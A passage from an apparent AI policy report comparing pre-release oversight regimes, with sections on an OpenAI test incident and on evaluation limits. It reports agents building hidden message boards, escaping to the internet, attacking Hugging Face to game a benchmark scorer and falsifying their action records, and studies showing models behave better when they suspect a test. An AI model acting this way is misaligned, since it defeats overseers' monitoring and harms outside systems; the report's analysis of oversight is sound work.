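The federal review is harder to classify. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order rules out licensing but creates the main thing a licensing system would need, a government benchmark for dangerous capabilities. Just Security, a legal journal, notes that compulsory licensing would need authority from an existing or new statute. Two think tanks from opposite political sides think it has arrived anyway. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary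 in name only, and Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) drew a similar conclusion in June from the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6. They are probably right about the largest companies, which is why the table gives the federal answer "on paper". A smaller company that has never seen the framework is under less pressure from it, at least until officials notice its model.

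The systems also differ in what they publish. China publishes its rule but not the scores. AISI sometimes publishes scores but has no rule about which are acceptable. In California, developers write and publish both their own rules and a summary of their results. Neither the rules nor the results of the federal review are public, and its framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown about it.

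Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, compared Chinese filing with a British register of algorithms used in central government. They classify the Chinese system as approval before market entry with little public disclosure, which agrees with the table. The British register requires departments to disclose a good deal but doesn't require a regulator's approval. The register and AISI's testing are both British but have almost nothing in common, so a label such as "the British approach" can mislead.

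Pi and colleagues also find that a register can do more than inform the public, for example by giving officials an overview of an entire industry. The table has no row for this, so it understates the usefulness of China's list, which helps the regulator more than it helps citizens.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, contrasts binding Chinese regulation with voluntary American frameworks. The contrast is accurate for federal law, but a binding California statute also applies to the model in this example, and China's binding test does not cover the model's most dangerous ability. Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*, sees a resemblance between the two countries because both governments want to see powerful models before release. This resemblance holds at submission, but if officials fail to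 reply, the chatbot can launch in America but not in China.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It was therefore close to the second variation above.

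In May, during training, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart started leaving each other notes in an internal service that supplies software packages, and then used the service to reach the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled a security incident involving the same service in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating. They repaired the service, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. By 8 July the agents had built a new message board.

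OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and took part anyway, while others refused.

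Their task was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must turn a given software flaw into a working attack and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Some of its tasks are impossible by mistake. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the proof without doing the task. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's summary puts more emphasis on the search for solutions online but also describes this mistaken belief.

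OpenAI had left its usual safeguards off to see what the models could do. In a later experiment, running the agents with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also concluded that its current monitoring of the models' reasoning, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI, whose conduct was at issue, produced both findings itself and with hindsight.

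The testing itself therefore caused the harm. Britain's AISI, the federal review and the European code all depend on capability tests of this general kind, and AISI had a smaller accident of its own the same month. A law that required more testing but not secure test environments could make such attacks more frequent.

OpenAI now monitors the reasoning of every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it uses tools in training or evaluation. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they should pause the activity. The company reports that responding to the incident has caused significant costs and delays to its research. The White House Accord may extend similar controls to other companies. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the signatories promised controls meant to keep models from accessing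 digital systems "in unexpected ways".

Outsiders would still depend on the companies to tell them when such controls fail. Axios found that the federal framework has no process for publicly reporting pre-release incidents, and reported that state laws do not cover what happened at Hugging Face. An expert at LawAI, a legal think tank, has called for mandatory incident reports, a power to investigate serious cases and more visibility into internal use. A revised FRONTIER Act might expand incident reporting, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and had already documented 44 cases of agents misbehaving, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

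The METR investigation took three researchers six days at OpenAI's offices and about $400,000 in free computing credits. The researchers had so much material that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI decided which dates and questions they could examine, excluding its own handling of the incident, and could redact non-public information. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their editing decisions. Investigators with legal powers would have less reason to worry about this, but a government would have to pay for people with the same skills.

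### Models that recognise a test

A gate based on testing relies on the model behaving the same way afterwards as it did in the test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a 2025 study by OpenAI and the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, casts doubt on this. The researchers trained two models to follow written rules against deception, then placed them in situations that gave them a reason to deceive, for example by hiding information or sabotaging a task.

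After the training, the rate of covert misbehaviour in one of the models, o3, fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers removed these remarks, misbehaviour became more common, so at least part of the improvement came from the models' suspicion that they were being tested.

The Hugging Face agents went further by reading the benchmark's paper and code to work out how OpenAI would score them, then looking for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsifications, all small in scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The agents were wrong about the scoring, but an examiner who relies on such transcripts still can't assume the records are accurate.

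The usual proposal is to make tests more realistic. A model has less reason to suspect a test if the websites work and the people answer, but testers have to keep it away from real websites and real people, as AISI's accident in July showed. Building a convincing imitation is safer, though AISI needed five months to simulate a single company network. Examiners could also read the model's reasoning for signs of suspicion, but companies rarely give outsiders the access this requires, and the method will work less well if models learn to control what they write, as Astra sometimes could.

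### Abilities that testers miss

Testers can show that a model has an ability by getting the model to use it. If they can't, the model may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it too little time, poor tools or the wrong instructions.

A normal hacking test gives one agent one task. In the message board case in July, hundreds of agents divided up the work, and some accepted a high risk of failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Together they did things that none could have done alone. The agents most responsible also used an exceptionally large amount of reasoning. A tester who ran a single agent with an ordinary amount of reasoning would have underestimated the danger, even if the model was honest and the task was well designed.

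Testers could allow larger budgets and let many agents cooperate. GPT-6 Astra's median cost on AISI's hardest range was $429. If each of 1,200 agents cost that much, one group test would cost about $515,000. AISI could afford that occasionally, but it would take about 5% of the American centre's annual budget. The test would also be riskier, since a larger group of agents is harder to contain.

An easier remedy is a safety margin, which the European code already requires. The company treats a model as dangerous somewhat before the tests show that it is. But some harmless models would then face restrictions, and nobody knows how wide the margin should be, because it is meant to cover abilities that nobody has observed.

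### Changes after release

Suppose the chatbot passes every gate in March. In April the company lets it think ten times longer about each question, and in May it adds a tool that runs code. The weights and training compute stay the same, but the chatbot may now be much better at hacking than the version the authorities heard about.

These changes would not clearly trigger a new check at any of the gates. China requires only an in-house assessment after an important update. California requires another transparency report for a substantially modified model, but a model given more time and a new tool may not count as substantially modified. AISI can test the chatbot again if it has the staff, and the Commission can ask questions or order an evaluation once it learns of the change.

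The tool raises a further problem because it makes the chatbot more like an agent. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely they act in the real world. A test that checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

Retesting after every significant change would close most of the gap, but if the company made one such change a month and each required a 30-day review, some version of the chatbot would always be under review. The company would also have a reason to describe every change as minor, so someone else would have to define "significant". Testing at fixed intervals, as in the FRONTIER Act's six-monthly assessments, would take less time, but this company could make six changes between one assessment and the next. A quick automated test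 of each update, with a full examination only when the score jumps, would also take less time, though the quick test would miss whatever its designers hadn't thought to measure.
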